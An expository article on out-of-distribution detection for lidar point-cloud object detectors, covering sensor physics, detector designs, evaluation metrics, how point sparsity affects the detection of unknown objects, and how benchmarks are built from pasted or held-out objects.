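# Out-of-distribution detection for lidar point-cloud object detectors

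## How a lidar object detector works and how it fails on unknown objects

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input differs from the data on which a machine-learning model was trained. A lidar object detector is a neural network that takes a laser scanner's measurements and outputs boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects. Automated vehicles rely on such detectors because lidar measures distance directly, while a camera image only allows an estimate. Every detector has a fixed list of classes, often between three and ten, but streets contain many objects outside that list, such as strollers, bike racks, lost cargo and animals. Researchers call these unknown objects out-of-distribution (OOD) and objects from the trained classes in-distribution (ID).

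Out-of-distribution detection is an old problem in image classification but a fairly new one for lidar. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, believed they were the first to study it for 3D detectors. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still described it as relatively underexplored for lidar. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* that current lidar models assume a closed set of classes and often fail to recognise anything outside it.

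### From laser pulse to point cloud

A lidar sends out a short pulse of near-infrared light and times the echo. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the range as r = cΔt / 2n, where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and n the refractive index of air, which is about 1. An echo after 200 nanoseconds therefore comes from a surface 30 metres away. They approximate the strength of the echo as

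P = E · (cηA / 2r²) · β · T

where E is the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiving aperture, β the reflectance of the surface (which depends on its material and on the angle at which the beam strikes it) and T the loss in the air between. Because of the r² term, a surface at 100 metres returns a hundredth of the power that the same surface returns at 10 metres. Eye-safety rules limit how far a manufacturer can compensate with a stronger laser.

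Each pulse measures distance in one direction, so the sensor has to sweep its surroundings, most commonly by spinning. Velodyne's *HDL-32E User Manual* (2018) describes 32 lasers, each paired with its own detector, in a housing that turns 5 to 20 times a second and takes about 694,000 measurements per second. The data sheet, *HDL-32E* (2018), lists a vertical field of view from 10.67° above the horizontal to 30.67° below it, with 1.33° between neighbouring beams. The beams spread apart with distance, so few of them hit a distant object.

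The range, the angle of the beam and the angle of the housing give each echo a position x, y, z. The fourth number is intensity, which on this sensor is a calibrated reflectivity. Values from 0 to 100 stand for diffuse surfaces such as clothing or tree trunks, and values from 101 to 255 for retroreflectors such as road signs and licence plates. Other lidars use other scales, which matters when objects are moved from one dataset into another. When a pulse returns no measurement, for example because it went into the sky, the sensor records a distance of zero.

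One full sweep of the lidar produces a point cloud, or scan. Much of the later work relies on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore recorded with an HDL-32E lidar. This sensor turns 20 times a second and fires about 35,000 pulses per turn. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) reports about 30,000 points per frame. A 64-beam lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset produces about 180,000. Developers using nuScenes commonly merge several successive sweeps, correcting for the vehicle's motion, so the detector's input is often denser than a single scan.

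### From point cloud to boxes

An image network takes a full grid of pixels as input, but a point cloud is an unordered list of points, and most of the space they span is empty. Detectors therefore start by sorting the points into cells. Two designs recur in the literature on unknown objects, and they differ mainly in their first and last steps.

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) divides the ground into squares 16 centimetres wide and treats the column above each square as one cell, called a pillar. On scans from KITTI, a driving benchmark with the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist, only 6,000 to 9,000 pillars contain any points, and about 97% are empty. Nine numbers describe each point: its position in three dimensions, its intensity, its offset from the average point of its pillar in three directions, and its offset from the pillar's centre in two. A small network turns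 these numbers into 64 features and keeps the largest value of each feature across the pillar's points, so each non-empty pillar becomes one vector of 64 numbers, however many points it contains. The detector places these vectors at their pillars' positions on the ground, forming an image-like grid seen from above. An ordinary two-dimensional convolutional network then turns this grid into the bird's-eye-view feature map, in which each location stores a vector describing that patch of ground and its surroundings.

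CenterPoint, by Yin and colleagues, can also start from pillars, but the common version uses voxels, small boxes that divide the height as well. On nuScenes, each voxel measures 10 by 10 by 20 centimetres. Three-dimensional convolutions process the occupied voxels, and the network flattens the result into the same kind of overhead map.

The designs also differ in how they turn the map into boxes. PointPillars places boxes of preset size, called anchors, at every location. The car anchor is 1.6 metres wide, 3.9 metres long and 1.5 metres high, and is used in two orientations. For each anchor, the network outputs class scores and corrections to position, size and heading. Non-maximum suppression then removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one. CenterPoint has no anchors. It outputs one heatmap per class and treats each local peak, a cell with a higher value than its eight neighbours, as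 the centre of an object of that class. The peak's value is the confidence, and the detector reads the object's size, heading, height above ground and velocity at the same location.

Either way, the input and output have the same form, described in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024). The input is a table of N points with four values each. The output is a list of boxes, each with seven numbers (three for the centre, three for length, width and height, one for rotation) and K logits, one per known class. A logit is a raw score that can take any value. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ) maps a logit l to the range from 0 to 1, so a logit of 2 becomes a confidence of 0.88 and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05. Some detectors instead use the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the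 exponentials for all classes, so raising the confidence for one class lowers it for the others. The detector then discards boxes whose confidence is below a cut-off. Neither function has an output for objects unlike anything in the training data.

Training determines what the confidence score means. For PointPillars, an anchor is a positive example if its overlap with a labelled car (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is above 0.6, and a negative example if it is below 0.45. The loss ignores anchors in between. For CenterPoint, the target is a small peak at each labelled centre in the heatmap for that object's class, and zero almost everywhere else. Yin and colleagues had to widen the peaks because most of the map is background. The network therefore learns to separate labelled objects from whatever else was in the training scans. The loss doesn't train it to give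 low scores to kinds of object that were absent from those scans. If a bike rack produces features close to those of a standing person, we should expect a high peak in the pedestrian heatmap.

Lang and colleagues listed such mistakes as ordinary errors before anyone treated them as a separate problem. Their detector easily confused pedestrians with poles and tree trunks, detected vans and trams as cars, and in one case detected a pedestrian and a table together as a cyclist.

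### What counts as unknown

An input is out-of-distribution for an image classifier if it belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. For a network that sorts handwritten digits, this means a picture of anything other than a digit. Huang and colleagues point out that this definition does not work for detection, because a detector trains on both the foreground classes it should report and the background it should ignore. The background includes every object that is not foreground, so the two together cover all possible objects, and no object would count as unknown under the classifier's definition.

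To avoid this problem, they measure against the foreground alone. They ask whether an object is foreground or background, whether the training data includes objects of its kind (a dataset recorded only in Europe lacks objects not sold there), and whether the detector, which is never perfect, classifies it as foreground. The answers to these three yes-or-no questions give eight types.

| Type | Object | In the training data | Gets a box | Example from Huang and colleagues |
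|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | foreground | yes | yes | – |
| 2 | foreground | yes | no | – |
| 3 | foreground | no | yes | a cyclist with a dog on his back |
| 4 | foreground | no | no | a person in a costume |
| 5 | background | yes | yes | a common traffic cone boxed as a pedestrian |
| 6 | background | yes | no | a common bush |
| 7 | background | no | yes | an uncommon bike rack boxed as a person |
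| 8 | background | no | no | – |

They count types 3 to 8 as out-of-distribution but study only types 3, 5 and 7, the ones that come with a box. They leave type 4 to research on missed objects and set aside types 6 and 8 because, they argue, an unboxed background object does not affect the detector or anything downstream of it.

Under this scheme, an out-of-distribution object can be common in the training data. The traffic cone of type 5, for example, may have appeared in hundreds of training scans. An out-of-distribution object can also be detected correctly, as the cyclist with the dog is. A method that flags him follows the definition but casts doubt on a box that the vehicle needs. The type of an object also depends on the detector. A bike rack that scores 0.86 as a pedestrian belongs to type 7 if the cut-off is 0.3 and to type 8 if it is 0.9.

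The weakest part, to my mind's eye of an engineer at least, would be the word "background".

The background category covers any object outside a dataset's list of classes, whether or not a vehicle has to avoid it. A detector can safely ignore a bush but not a crate in the lane, yet on a strict reading the crate is also type 8, an unboxed background object that supposedly affects nothing downstream. Kösel and colleagues instead define unknown objects as those a detector should report even though they fit no training class, such as strollers, animals, debris and carts.

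### Four failures

The eight types sort objects. Someone who has to repair the system needs to sort failures, because the remedies differ.

A detector may label an unknown object as a known class. Kösel and colleagues show a nuScenes scene in which CenterPoint boxed a stroller as a bicycle and several pedestrians. Because a real object is there, the vehicle should keep a box but not rely on the label or on any motion prediction based on it. Since the detector does output a box for the object, a natural remedy is to give each detection an OOD score, a number that should be higher the less the object resembles the training data.

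The detector may also give an unknown object no box at all. If unlabelled strollers appear in the training scans, the loss treats them as background and the network learns to suppress them. Kösel and colleagues removed the scenes containing their unknown classes from the training data partly for this reason. An unfamiliar shape can also be enough by itself to cause a miss. When Kösel and colleagues squashed and stretched known objects to make artificial unknown ones, the detector missed most of them. Scoring detections can't help when there is no detection to score, so a method has to produce new boxes (open-set 3D detection) or score the individual points (anomaly segmentation).

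Detectors also predict boxes where there is no relevant object. Huang and colleagues show PointPillars reporting a bike rack as a pedestrian with 0.86 confidence and a signboard as a pedestrian with 0.74. A vehicle might brake hard for either. Raising the cut-off above 0.86 would remove both, but also every real pedestrian who scores lower. The right response is to drop the box, or at least the pedestrian label, whereas the stroller's box should be kept. Kösel and colleagues make this distinction between their aim and that of an earlier method, LS-VOS, which looks for boxes where the detector should have predicted nothing. In practice, one score may be high in both cases. Their own method flagged a signboard that CenterPoint had boxed as a pedestrian and a mail truck, a known object with an unusual body, so the vehicle cannot tell from a high score which of these cases it has met.

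Finally, the whole scan may be unusual. Li and Ibanez-Guzman note that fog, rain, dust and snow scatter and absorb the light, which lowers T in the echo equation across the entire scene. Using a different lidar causes sensor shift by changing the beam arrangement and the intensity values. Every object in such a scan can look strange even though it belongs to a known class. Flagging the objects one by one would miss the common cause, so the scan as a whole needs its own score.

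### How the measures work

Most studies measure how well an OOD score separates detections of known objects from detections of unknown ones. This requires matching detections to labelled objects. Kösel and colleagues match a detection to an object if their centres are less than 0.5 metres apart, seen from above, and give the detection the object's label, "known" or "unknown". They exclude unmatched detections. The match rate is the share of labelled objects with a detection close enough for them to be included in the evaluation.

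Suppose ten detections remain, with these invented scores:

| Real object | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| stroller | unknown | 0.90 |
| tyre on the road | unknown | 0.70 |
| half-hidden bicycle | known | 0.60 |
| pedestrian | known | 0.35 |
| bus | known | 0.30 |
| bike rack | unknown | 0.25 |
| truck | known | 0.20 |
| pedestrian | known | 0.15 |
| car | known | 0.10 |
| car | known | 0.05 |

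AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown object has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Three unknown and seven known objects form 21 pairs. The stroller and the tyre each outscore all seven known objects, and the bike rack outscores four, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 85.7%. Random scores would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

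FPR-95 is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects. Lower is better. The name stands for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, with known objects as the positive class. With only seven known objects, the system must accept all seven to reach 95%, so the threshold must be 0.60 to include the bicycle. At that threshold, the system also accepts the bike rack, one of the three unknown objects, so FPR-95 is 1/3, or 33.3%. If unknown objects are the positive class instead, the threshold must be low enough to flag all three. The system then also flags the bicycle, one pedestrian and the bus, so FPR-95 is 3/7, or 42.9%.

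The remaining measures use precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected items that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that was selected. Precision and recall trace a curve as the threshold changes, and AUPR is the area under that curve. AUPR-E (for "error") takes unknown objects as the target class. They are at ranks 1, 2 and 6 in the table, where precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/6, which gives an average of 83.3%. AUPR-S (for "success") takes known objects as the target class and is calculated from the bottom of the table up, which gives 93.8%. Chance level for each measure is roughly the target class's share of the data, here 30% for AUPR-E and 70% for AUPR-S, rather than 50%.

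Average precision (AP) is the same kind of area. In benchmarks that score individual points, the items are points and the class to find is anomalies, so ten points with the scores above would have an AP of 83.3%. In object detection, the items are boxes ranked by confidence, and recall is measured against all labelled objects, including those the detector missed. nuScenes counts a box as correct if its centre is within a set distance of the centre of a labelled object of the same class. It averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and over the classes to get the mean AP, or mAP.

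That difference in recall is large when the detector misses objects. If the example had a fourth unknown object, a crate for which the detector produced no box, AUROC, FPR-95 and both AUPR values would not change, because the crate would not be in the table. An AP for unknown objects that counts the crate would fall from 83.3% to 62.5%.

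## How few points an unknown object returns

A detector may give a crate no box because its training data contained no crates, or because so few laser pulses hit the crate that no network could have found it. Geometry sets the number of pulses. Take an upright object of width w and height h that faces the sensor at range R. If R is much larger than the object, the object spans an angle of about w/R radians horizontally and h/R vertically. Let neighbouring measurements be a radians apart horizontally and b radians apart vertically. Then about w/(aR) columns and h/(bR) rows of pulses land on the object, and the expected number of points is

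N ≈ wh / (abR²)

Doubling the range leaves a quarter of the points. This loss comes on top of the weakening of each echo with distance.

A box 0.5 metres wide and 0.4 metres high returns about four points at 20 metres and fewer than one at 50. The data sheet *HDL-32E* gives a vertical spacing of 1.33° and a horizontal spacing between 0.1° and 0.4°. At the 20 turns a second used for nuScenes, each laser fires about 1,080 times per turn, so the horizontal spacing is 0.33°. In radians the spacings are 0.0232 and 0.0058, so the number of points N is about 1,500/R² at a range of R metres.

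With a denser sensor, an object's returns become sparse only at a longer range. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of road hazards recorded with an Ouster OS1-128, whose 128 beams cover 45° vertically, or about 0.35° per beam. The scans contain around 100,000 points, roughly 780 per beam, which would fit 1,024 firings per beam per turn with some pulses returning nothing. In that case the horizontal spacing is also 0.35° and N is about 5,300/R². For comparison, the table also includes a car seen from behind, 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high.

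| Range | Box, 32 beams | Box, 128 beams | Car, 32 beams | Car, 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 15 | 53 | 180 | 632 |
| 20 m | 3.7 | 13 | 45 | 158 |
| 30 m | 1.7 | 5.9 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 m | 0.6 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 25 |
| 100 m | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

These figures are averages over where the beams fall. At 20 metres, neighbouring rows of the 32-beam sensor are 46 centimetres apart, which is more than the height of the box. In about six positions out of seven, one row crosses the box and returns four or five points in a horizontal line. In the rest, the box sits between two rows and returns nothing. Even when a row hits the box, a single line of points gives the detector a width but no height.

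The number of points depends on beam spacing as well as the number of beams, and manufacturers space beams differently. Velodyne (2019) lists 32 channels for another model, the Puck 32MR, but some of its beams are only 0.33° apart. With that vertical spacing and 0.33° horizontal spacing, the box at 20 metres would return about 15 points.

Objects that lie flat return fewer points than the formula predicts. A board of length l lying on the road at range R from a sensor at height H spans a vertical angle of about lH/R², so the number of points it returns is inversely proportional to R³. A board of 0.5 by 0.4 metres, 20 metres from a 32-beam sensor mounted 1.8 metres above the road, would return 0.3 points on average.

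### What else removes evidence

The formula assumes a clear line of sight and an echo for every pulse. A car parked in front of a stroller blocks some of the pulses. The remaining points may cover only a handle and one wheel, and a detector can flag that fragment as unknown even if its training data included strollers.

Dark surfaces and surfaces at a slant return weak echoes, because both lower the reflectance β in the echo equation. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) calculates β as ρ · cos θ, where ρ is the reflectivity of the material and θ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the surface. The paper uses this formula to give realistic intensities to artificial objects inserted into real scans. Velodyne quotes the Puck 32MR's range as 120 metres for a target that reflects 10% of the light.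 If the weakest usable echo is the same in every case, a surface that reflects 2.5% disappears beyond 60 metres, and a 10% surface tilted by 60° disappears beyond about 85 metres. The formula describes matt surfaces. Polished metal reflects most of the light in one direction, so the sensor may record no echo unless the metal faces it.

Low objects are also hard to tell apart from the ground, because one row of points on a low box looks much like one row on a bump in the road. Nekrasov and colleagues tried Patchwork++, a program that removes road points so that objects stand out. It worked at short range, but farther away, or on roads with varying geometry, it often classified objects as ground or left parts of the ground behind as false objects.

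The detector loses more detail when it sorts the points into voxels. The face of the box covers about five by two of the voxels CenterPoint uses on nuScenes, and the lower row may also contain road. The feature map computed from these voxels is much coarser. *HD-OOD3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2024) combines the features of three-by-three blocks of cells in this map and gives the radius of the area each block covers as 2.1 metres. A single cell must therefore be wider than the box, so its feature vector describes both the box and whatever is beside it.

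### Merging successive scans

Developers usually merge several scans to get more points, as those using nuScenes commonly do. Merging ten scans, taken at 20 per second, would raise the box at 20 metres from about four points to 37. If the vehicle is moving, the rows also cross the box at slightly different heights and fill some of the gaps. If the vehicle is stationary, the pulses hit the same places in every scan, so the extra points add little information about the box's shape.

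The correction for the vehicle's motion works only for stationary objects. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in the 0.45 seconds between the first and tenth scans, so the merged cloud shows it with a trail that more than doubles its apparent length. A dog running across the road leaves a similar trail. The detector can learn what trails look like for the classes in its training data, but that data contains no such examples for the dog.

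Soum-Fontez and colleagues preferred Argoverse 2 because they considered the trails a problem. This driving dataset was recorded with two 32-beam lidars, and its single scans are denser. With CenterPoint as the detector, the match rate for unknown objects was 24.1% in Argoverse 2 and 12.9% in nuScenes. The two datasets have different unknown classes, so density may account for only part of the gap.

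Merging scans could help most with small, distant hazards, but the STU results do not show whether it does, because Nekrasov and colleagues trained and tested on single scans even though the dataset contains continuous sequences.

### Sparsity and novelty

By the formula, a car 50 metres from the 32-beam sensor returns about seven points, as many as the box at 14 metres. A detector may give both a confidence of 0.5, but for different reasons. The car's points could equally come from a hedge or a wall, so a well-trained network should be unsure. More training would help little here, but more points would help a lot. The box may have a clear outline that resembles nothing in the training data, and more points might only confirm that it is unfamiliar.

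Test results can obscure whether an OOD score detects unknown objects or just objects with few points. If the unknown objects in a test are mostly smaller than the known ones, a score that only counted points would separate them better than chance. On a real road, the same score would constantly flag distant cars, because they also return few points.

Statisticians call uncertainty from noisy or missing measurements aleatoric, and uncertainty from gaps in what a model has learned epistemic. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, measured both in a lidar vehicle detector. For the epistemic part they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some of the network's layers. They ran the detector 40 times on each candidate object and looked at how far the 40 answers disagreed. With p as the vehicle probability from one run, and entropy H(p)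 = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), their measure of disagreement is the mutual information:

MI = H(average p) − average H(p)

Suppose all 40 runs give the distant car a probability of 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the runs are both 0.69, so mutual information (MI) is zero. Now suppose 20 runs give the car 0.99 and the other 20 give it 0.01. The average is still 0.5, but each run has an entropy of only 0.06, so MI is about 0.64. MI measures how much the runs' predictions differ, so it can distinguish these cases even though their average confidence is the same.

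For the aleatoric part, Feng and colleagues added an output that predicts the variance of each box coordinate. With λ as the logarithm of that variance, the training loss for a coordinate is

½ · exp(−λ) · |error| + ½ · λ

The network can reduce the penalty for an error by predicting a large variance, but a large variance also increases the loss through the second term. The network therefore learns to predict large variances where its errors tend to be large.

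In one study, a detector was trained on 9,918 scans from KITTI and tested on 2,010. Aleatoric uncertainty about the box's position rose with distance (correlation 0.54), while epistemic uncertainty hardly changed (−0.03). Aleatoric uncertainty was higher for a vehicle's hidden corners than for the corners facing the sensor. Epistemic uncertainty about class was often high for vans, trucks and false detections, all rare or absent in the training data.

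I would call this the best evidence that the two causes are separable, if it were not so lopsided.

Feng and colleagues based their finding about distance on a correlation over the whole test set, but their finding about unfamiliar objects on individual scenes. The correlation concerns the position of the box, since they did not model aleatoric uncertainty about the class. In their data, entropy and mutual information rose and fell together, without the clean split in the invented example. The 40 runs slowed the detector to 0.3 scans per second.

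*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that aleatoric uncertainty about both class and position correlates more strongly with distance in lidar detections than in camera detections. It attributes the difference to the point cloud becoming sparser with distance.

### Results by distance

Few studies break down their results by distance or point count, and most of these breakdowns are for known objects. *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2018) splits KITTI cars into four distance bands. Its baseline detector's AP falls from 72% in the nearest band to 26% in the farthest. The detector was trained on cars, so an unfamiliar class cannot explain the fall.

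Nekrasov and colleagues provide a rare breakdown by distance of results for unknown objects. Their best method trains three networks separately and uses their disagreement as the OOD score. Its AP for anomaly points was 7.6% within 10 metres, 8.5% from 10 to 20, 3.4% from 20 to 30, 0.4% from 30 to 40 and 0.03% from 40 to 50. None of the other four methods exceeded 0.03% in the last band. AP also depends on how rare anomaly points are, which may vary between bands, so these figures do not isolate the effect of distance on the OOD score. The same method's AP also varied with object size, from 14.4% on the sequences with the largest objects to 2.5% on those with the smallest.

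A dropout score of the kind that had looked promising on KITTI vehicles never exceeded 0.53% in any band. One likely reason is that the networks often gave anomalies a known label with high confidence. One network, for example, labelled a chair as a vehicle. The score measures disagreement between runs, so it can't detect an error that every run makes.

A comparison with cameras suggests that unknown objects are hard to detect in lidar partly because they return few points, not only because they are new to the network. Nekrasov and colleagues applied one method, RbA, to both kinds of data. Its AP was 1.6% on the lidar validation scans and 37% on front-camera images, which they scored on the lidar points within the camera's view. The hazards were meant to be new to both networks, but the images contained far more detail. The networks, training data and fields of view also differed, so the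 gap does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

Detectors can also mistake sparse known objects for anomalies. Mosco and colleagues inserted artificial anomalies into scans from SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded with a 40-beam lidar, and their method reached an AP of only 4.0% with one anomaly per affected scan. They suspect that it mistook the many sparse known objects there for anomalies. The method reached 10.6% on a 64-beam dataset and 6.8% on a 32-beam dataset, both prepared in the same way, so the number of beams alone cannot explain the differences.

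### The five-point cut-offs

Both training and testing tend to leave out the sparsest objects. Kösel and colleagues remove every object with fewer than five points before making their artificial unknown objects, so that the rest are representative enough to learn from. Soum-Fontez and colleagues kept this limit when they tested the same technique. A classifier trained this way has no artificial unknown objects with fewer than five points to learn from, so its score for a real unknown object that sparse is an extrapolation.

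The STU benchmark counts only anomalies within 50 metres that have at least five points (one passage says more than five). Nekrasov and colleagues set the point minimum to test on anomalies that a method could detect, and the distance limit because SemanticKITTI, on which they partly trained their networks, has no labels beyond 50 metres. But by the formula, the example box returns five points only up to about 32 metres from their 128-beam sensor, and up to 17 metres from the 32-beam one. At 45 metres, an object needs a face of about 0.4 square metres, twice that of the box, to return five points on average. The AP of 0.03% in the last band was therefore measured on the larger hazards at that distance.

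Nekrasov and colleagues labelled anomalies up to 150 metres away, but the benchmark excludes those beyond 50 metres from scoring. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds.

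## How detectors are tested on unknown objects

To measure AP at any distance, researchers need labelled hazards, and driving datasets contain very few because their developers label what they want a detector to find. Soum-Fontez and colleagues count five classes each in KITTI and ONCE (a Chinese dataset of a million scenes) and three in the Waymo Open Dataset. A mattress lying in one of these recordings has no label of its own, so researchers can't use it to score a method.

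Labels from one dataset are also hard to reuse in another because lidars differ in beam arrangement and intensity values, as Huang and colleagues point out. Recording new hazards is slow. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) notes that anomalies rarely appear in ordinary traffic, so recording teams have to choose them and place them by hand, and cannot stage any that would endanger people. Of the 16 anomaly datasets it surveys, all public by February 2023, only those in the CODA family included lidar scans, and these had no anomaly labels in 3D. Several teams have since released scans with point-by-point labels, most recently *DriveOSS* (2026), but testing box detectors requires labelled boxes. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, identifies the shortage of varied real-world datasets as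 the main obstacle to the lidar work.

Well-labelled unknown objects are also hard to find, because a developer who had a few thousand labelled strollers, for example, would add strollers to the training classes. Researchers have therefore either pasted objects from elsewhere into the point clouds or left some labelled classes out of the detector's training.

### Inserting objects into real scans

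Huang and colleagues built their test from KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled scans. They trained PointPillars on 3,712 of them and kept the other 3,769 for validation. Some of their unknown objects came from CARLA, a driving simulator. Others were objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores, or background objects in KITTI that a detector had mistaken for pedestrians. They sorted these background objects by hand into potted plants, bike racks and three kinds of sign. They also picked out motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators from Waymo, which labels all vehicles as one class.

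To make a test scan, their program adds the points of a randomly chosen object to a randomly chosen scan. The object keeps its original distance from the sensor, since a crate recorded at 10 metres and moved to 40 would have about sixteen times as many points as a real crate at that distance. Its direction is random. The program adjusts the object's intensities to be closer to those in KITTI. It then rejects the scan if the object overlaps another one, if the detector's predictions for the original objects change, or if the detector does not report the new object with a confidence above 0.3.

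Because of the 0.3 rule, every unknown object in the test has a box to score. This makes OOD scores easier to compare, but the rule removes every object that the detector ignored, so the test can't measure how often that happens. The rule also ties the test to one detector. Huang and colleagues say that in practice the same objects fooled several models, but two groups with different detectors would still get different test scans.

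Kösel and colleagues object that a network could recognise signs of pasting instead of the object itself. A real crate blocks the pulses that hit it, leaving a gap in the points behind it. When a crate is pasted into a scan, the road points behind it remain, so the scan contains two echoes in a direction where the lidar would normally have recorded one. The intensities of the pasted points may also not match their surroundings.

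Huang and colleagues deliberately left out the shadows of pasted objects. Their detector had been trained on scans with pasted objects, a common way to give a network more examples, so it had already seen objects without shadows. This reasonably addresses the worry that the detector would behave strangely, but not the objection about scoring. In the test, every known object is real and has a shadow, while every unknown object is pasted and has none, so a score that reacted only to missing shadows would do very well.

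A control experiment could show whether a method detects unknown objects or just the pasting. Bogdoll and colleagues describe such a control in Fishyscapes, a camera benchmark that also includes pasted objects from known classes. If a method flags those too, it is detecting the pasting. The lidar equivalent would be to paste KITTI cars into KITTI scans and count how many the out-of-distribution score flags.

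The results for the different sources give a little evidence that intensity and sensor mismatch is not the main factor in how easily objects are flagged. If it were, CARLA and Waymo objects should be easy to flag and KITTI objects hard. With the detector's softmax confidence as the score, AUROC was 96.0% for CARLA objects and 83.2% for Waymo objects. For KITTI's own objects, it was 95.6% for the ignored ones and 82.8% for those mistaken for pedestrians. All four groups lack shadows, so the comparison can't show whether missing shadows make objects easier to flag.

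Huang and colleagues list realistic intensities and realistic object placement as future work. Placing objects in a random direction can put an excavator behind a wall that no lidar pulse could have passed through. The researchers also plan to add unusual foreground objects, such as a cyclist with a dog on his back.

### Holding out rare classes

Kösel and colleagues use unusual objects already present in the nuScenes scenes, so they don't need to paste any in. The nuScenes annotators labelled more kinds of object than the official detection benchmark uses, and the benchmark calls the extra kinds void classes. Kösel and colleagues treat nine of these as unknown. They removed every training scene that contained one of the nine, about 35% of the training data. This lowered mAP on the known classes only slightly, from 55.6% to 54.1%. They tested on the 150 validation scenes because the official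 test set lacks the labels they needed.

The result, the nuScenes OOD benchmark, has 204,528 labelled known objects in ten classes and these unknown ones:

| Unknown class | Labelled objects | Share of unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| pushable or pullable object | 3,332 | 73.8% |
| debris | 620 | 13.7% |
| bicycle rack | 274 | 6.1% |
| stroller | 131 | 2.9% |
| police vehicle | 73 | 1.6% |
| animal | 37 | 0.8% |
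| ambulance | 30 | 0.7% |
| personal mobility device | 16 | 0.4% |
| wheelchair | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 4,513 | |

Nearly three quarters of the unknown objects are things that people push or pull, such as carts. A method could miss every animal, ambulance and personal mobility device and still detect more than 98% of the unknown objects. These counts include repeats, because annotators label an object again in every annotated frame where it appears, so the 37 labelled animals may be only a handful of individuals.

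The mix of classes affects which method performs best. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of an earlier method's lead to the many small unknown objects in the validation set. That method trains on artificial unknown objects, most of which it makes by shrinking known ones.

Both papers by Kösel's group compare design choices, such as which features to use, on the same validation scans that produce their main results. This tends to overstate how well the chosen version performs. *DriveOSS* uses validation scans to set its threshold for calling a point an outlier, then keeps that threshold for the test.

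Changing the test can also change how methods rank. Normalizing flows, which estimate how probable a detection's features are under the training data, had the highest AUROC in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, at 90.3%. When Kösel and colleagues rebuilt that method for nuScenes, its AUROC was the lowest of seven methods, at 67.0%, and varied widely between runs. They also used a different detector and dataset, so the switch from pasted to real objects may not be the main cause of the drop.

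Soum-Fontez and colleagues wanted more variety than nuScenes offers, where only about one in four evaluation scans contains an unknown object. In Argoverse 2 they treated eleven rare classes as unknown: motorcyclist, school bus, message board trailer, truck cab, articulated bus, stroller, motorcycle, mobile pedestrian crossing sign, wheeled rider, wheelchair and dog. The validation set has 1,391,546 labelled objects in the fifteen known classes and 28,271 in the unknown classes, six times as many unknown objects as nuScenes. Unknown objects make up about 2% of the labelled objects in both benchmarks.

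Unlike Kösel and colleagues, they kept training scans that contain unknown objects, because some of their methods learn from those objects. If the base detector also trains on these scans, without labels for unknown classes such as dogs, it may learn not to draw boxes around dogs that it would have boxed if its training data had contained none.

### Whether a rare class is a surprise

Objects from held-out classes have real shadows and intensities, and they appear where such objects are actually found. This makes them clearly better than pasted objects for testing box detectors, though it's less clear that they are surprising.

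Bogdoll and colleagues observe that the classes researchers exclude from training are usually not rare in the real world. Some hardly differ from known classes. In the Argoverse 2 split, "bus" is a known class while "school bus" and "articulated bus" are unknown. Labeling a school bus as a bus is sensible, but the evaluation counts it as an error unless the OOD score flags the box. Ambulances and police vehicles in nuScenes raise the same problem.

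The evaluation covers only the kinds of objects that the writers of the labeling instructions thought of, such as strollers, wheelchairs and dogs. It drops any object that belongs to neither the known nor the unknown classes. For example, the method of Kösel and colleagues correctly flagged a signboard, but this did not improve its score because signboards are in neither group.

These benchmarks therefore measure how well a method handles foreseeable objects that the detector was not trained on. It is an open empirical question whether good results on carts and school buses carry over to a collapsed scaffold. There is reason for caution, because the result changed from 96% to 83% between two sources of pasted objects, with the same score and the same detector.

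*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to searching the recordings themselves for unexpected objects. It defines a corner case as an object that blocks, or is about to block, a potential path of the vehicle and is also novel, either because it belongs to no common class or because it is an unusual example of one.

A program that needs no labels searched the million scenes of the ONCE dataset for unknown objects. It deletes the ground points and groups the remaining lidar points into clusters. If the line joining two neighbouring points runs almost along the laser beam, the points probably lie on different objects, one behind the other, so the program puts them in separate clusters. It then draws a box around each cluster in the camera image. An image network helps it discard boxes that lie mostly on background such as buildings or vegetation, and a detector helps it discard common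 objects. This left about 10% of the scenes. People checked these by eye and kept 1,057, or roughly 0.1% of the original million.

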